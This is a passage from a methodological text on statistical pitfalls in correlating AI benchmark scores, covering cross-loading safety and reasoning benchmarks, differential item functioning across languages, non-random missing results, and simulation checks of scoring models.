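The running example assumes that each benchmark measures only the capability in its name. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) tested this assumption for safety and reasoning. Ai2 fitted an item response model with several abilities to the results of 100 open-weight language models on 16 benchmarks, with over 34,000 questions. It did not specify in advance what each benchmark was supposed to measure. Ai2 found two main abilities, which it interprets as general reasoning and safety.

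The table shows how some of the benchmarks correlate with each ability. Ai2's safety scale runs from safe to unsafe, so the last column reverses the signs to make higher values mean safer.

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| WildJailbreak | Safety | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | 0.90 |
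| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen | Safety | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −0.89 | −0.21 |

BBQ tests social bias, but its questions also require a language model to keep track of people and evidence. WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge and gives credit for not providing it, so models that reason better score lower. ToxiGen correlates weakly with both abilities, perhaps because of a ceiling effect, since the average score is 92%.

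One misplaced benchmark can badly distort a correlation. Suppose safety and reasoning correlate at 0.2, and each has four benchmarks with the same loadings as in the running example. The plain averages should correlate at 0.16. If one of the safety benchmarks actually measures reasoning, as BBQ appears to, the averages correlate at 0.37. If one measures reasoning in reverse, like WMDP, the averages correlate at −0.10. An analyst could conclude that more capable systems are safer or less safe, depending on which of these two benchmarks the suite includes.

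A single benchmark can also mix abilities. WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful prompts, which mostly measure safety, and 250 harmless ones, which are more related to reasoning. HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text are much less related to safety than its other questions. An analyst can score such groups of questions separately, or let each benchmark load on both abilities. The second option corrects the labels, but averaging then inflates the correlation more, as in the earlier example with cross-loadings.

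A mixed benchmark typically correlates more with benchmarks for another capability than the fitted model allows. Ai2 found the same two abilities each time it repeated the analysis. Its model predicted held-out answers correctly 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method based on average scores. But all the language models in the analysis dated from March 2025 or earlier, and a different set of benchmarks could produce different abilities.

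### Questions that work differently for different systems

A factor model assumes that a question has the same difficulty and loading for every system. If one developer's training data resemble some of the mathematics questions, those questions are easier for its systems than for other systems of equal ability. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning.

The effect of an undeserved advantage on correlations depends on which capabilities and systems it affects. Suppose the correlation between mathematics and coding is 0.6, ignoring all other error. If half the systems receive an undeserved advantage of one unit in mathematics only, the correlation falls to 0.54. If the same systems receive the same advantage in coding as well, the correlation rises from 0.6 to 0.68. If the other half receives the coding advantage instead, the correlation falls to 0.28.

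Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, measured how much translation changes the difficulty of questions. They tested about 100 language models on MGSM's school mathematics problems in 11 languages and Global MMLU's academic questions in seven. They aligned each language's scale with the English one using the questions whose difficulty ranks were most stable, then looked for other questions that were easier or harder than this alignment predicted.

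On average, 48% of the MGSM questions and 32% of the MMLU questions shifted significantly. The proportions were highest for Swahili, at 63% for MGSM and 69% for MMLU. The shifts were large, averaging about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer across all tested questions.

Discriminations, which act as loadings, were much less consistent across languages than difficulties. On a scale where 1 means that all languages put the questions in the same order, agreement on MGSM was 0.526 for difficulty and 0.185 for discrimination. This is a reason to distrust weights estimated under other conditions. Noise may explain part of the gap, since discrimination estimates tend to be noisier, but Dhar and colleagues found that estimates from random halves of the language models agreed well within a language.

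The groups in this study are versions of the questions, all answered by the same language models. The study therefore doesn't measure how much question difficulty varies between groups of *systems*, which is what affects a correlation across systems. An analyst could use the same method to check for this by estimating difficulties separately for two developers' systems, aligning the scales using stable questions, and looking for questions whose difficulty shifts.

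No such test can detect an advantage that applies equally to every mathematics question, because that advantage looks exactly like higher ability in the data. Only new questions that neither developer could have prepared for would distinguish them.

### Results missing for a reason

Newer systems often lack results on older benchmarks, so whether a result is missing depends on ability, as with LiveCodeBench. Suppose an analyst has mathematics results for all systems but coding results only for the better half in mathematics. Even if both abilities could be observed directly, a correlation of 0.6 across all systems would fall to 0.41 among those with both results, because these systems differ less in mathematics.

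The slope for predicting coding from mathematics would still be 0.6, because the selection depends only on the predictor, but the slope for predicting mathematics from coding would be wrong. A joint model fitted to all the systems, including those without coding results, can recover the correlation if whether a result is missing depends only on results in the table, but not if developers withhold results that make their systems look bad.

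Sharma and colleagues could not extract an answer from 8.2% of the responses, mostly because of empty outputs, safety filters or technical failures. They dropped the language models with many missing answers and scored the few missing answers from the other models as wrong. Scoring many missing answers as wrong would have created an error shared across subjects, because a model that often failed to return an answer would look weak in all of them.

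A single faulty row can distort a correlation. Bulut found a SWE-bench run with a reported success rate of 69.6% whose data file marked every task as failed, and removed the run. If one of 50 systems wrongly appeared four standard deviations below average in both mathematics and coding, a correlation of 0.6 would rise to about 0.70. The analyst can catch such errors by comparing totals from the detailed data with the published totals. When results are simply missing, the analyst can check whether the affected systems are newer, larger or stronger than the others.

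### Two ways of sharing information

Two recent models score AI systems on several abilities at once, and each addresses some of these faults. Neither focuses on estimating Φ explicitly.

A four-axis Bayesian version of the Epoch Capabilities Index uses benchmark scores and includes groups of people as test-takers. Its axes are fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA", which covers mainly older question-answering benchmarks. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks have results, and the average test-taker has about six scores.

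With so little data, repeated runs of the software first produced two different sets of axes. They agreed on one set only after two assumptions were added: more expert groups of people must do at least as well as less expert ones on every ability, and each new AI model should tend to improve on the previous one in its family. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people and 18 older or smaller AI models differently on the agentic axis.

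The correlations among the four axes follow from the fitted abilities, so they depend partly on these assumptions. If newer AI models receive higher expected values on several axes, those axes will tend to correlate wherever results are scarce. Legacy QA is an extreme case because nobody has run the frontier models on the benchmarks that define it best. Their positions on this axis come from the assumptions, much like the coding scores of systems never tested on coding benchmarks. Ceiling effects may also contribute to this axis, since typical scores on those benchmarks were already around 90%.

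An analyst could use the model's posterior draws as plausible values, but pooling draws from several runs requires each axis to represent the same ability in all of them. Pooling draws from the early runs with different axes would give correlations between mixtures of abilities.

Xie and colleagues had far more data for their study of MMLU subjects. They made no assumption about the distribution of abilities, because it might be skewed or clustered. Their method treats each system's ability in each subject as a fixed unknown number, so there is no population Φ to estimate and no posterior to draw from.

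The correlations among the subject scores are correlations among estimates, and they depend on the penalty that pulls those scores together. Xie and colleagues chose the penalty's strength to predict answers well, which doesn't guarantee correct correlations. Their method also ignores skills common to only a few subjects, such as the quantitative skills they suspect mathematics and physics share.

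A useful sign of too much pooling in Xie and colleagues' results is the rise in the share of questions estimated to have no power to distinguish between language models. This share rose from 19.6% to 30.0% when they forced all subjects to share a single ability, because many questions that had been informative about their own subject looked useless as measures of the general ability. The change also moved 271 language models down more than 1,000 places in the ranking.

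The four-axis index has more suitable output for estimating Φ than the multi-task method because it gives a distribution for each ability, but its data are too sparse to determine the axes without strong assumptions. The multi-task method has enough data to avoid most of those assumptions, but it uses a penalty instead of estimating a correlation matrix. A model that estimates Φ explicitly and adds benchmark-specific abilities would work better than either.

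### Checking by simulation

An analyst can test a scoring method on data for which the right answer is known. Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues recommend simulating such data from the analyst's own fitted model. The same check could be used for correlations.

1. Fit the model to the real results and record its estimate of Φ.
2. Simulate abilities for the same number of systems, generate their results from the fitted model, and delete the results that are missing in the real table.
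3. Fit the model again to the simulated results and compute scores in the same way as before.
4. Correlate the scores and compare the result with the Φ used in step 2.

One simulated table is not enough because, with 50 systems, the correlation between draws varies from table to table with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The average over 200 simulated tables would have a standard error of about 0.01. In the running example, averages of many joint draws would correlate at roughly 0.70 across the simulations, which would reveal the inflation.

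Bulut ran this kind of check on 160 simulated leaderboards, each with 15 language models and six scaffolds. The estimated abilities of the simulated agents correlated at 0.99 with the true values. But the 95% intervals for untested combinations were too narrow, containing the true ability only 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the condition.

The simulation check can't detect that a model is wrong, because the simulated data obey the same model. For example, the question-level model that ignores benchmark-specific skills estimates Φ at 0.48. The simulated systems therefore have abilities that correlate at 0.48, and their scores correlate at 0.48 too. The model passes the check even though the true correlation is 0.6.

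The analyst should therefore also compare the simulated results with the real ones. In this case, estimates of mathematics ability from two halves of the suite would correlate at almost 1 in the simulated data and at 0.67 in the real data. Comparing score histograms, correlations between individual benchmarks, and difficulties in different groups of systems can reveal the other faults.

Outsiders can make many of these comparisons only if they have the models' answers to individual questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing these answers, partly because factor analysis of the questions can expose formatting effects and contamination.

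If a comparison reveals a fault, the analyst can measure its effect by running another simulation with the suspected fault added to the data and the original scoring method unchanged. With benchmark-specific skills added and a true correlation of 0.6, the question-level scores would again correlate at 0.48, so this fault alone lowers the correlation by 0.12.
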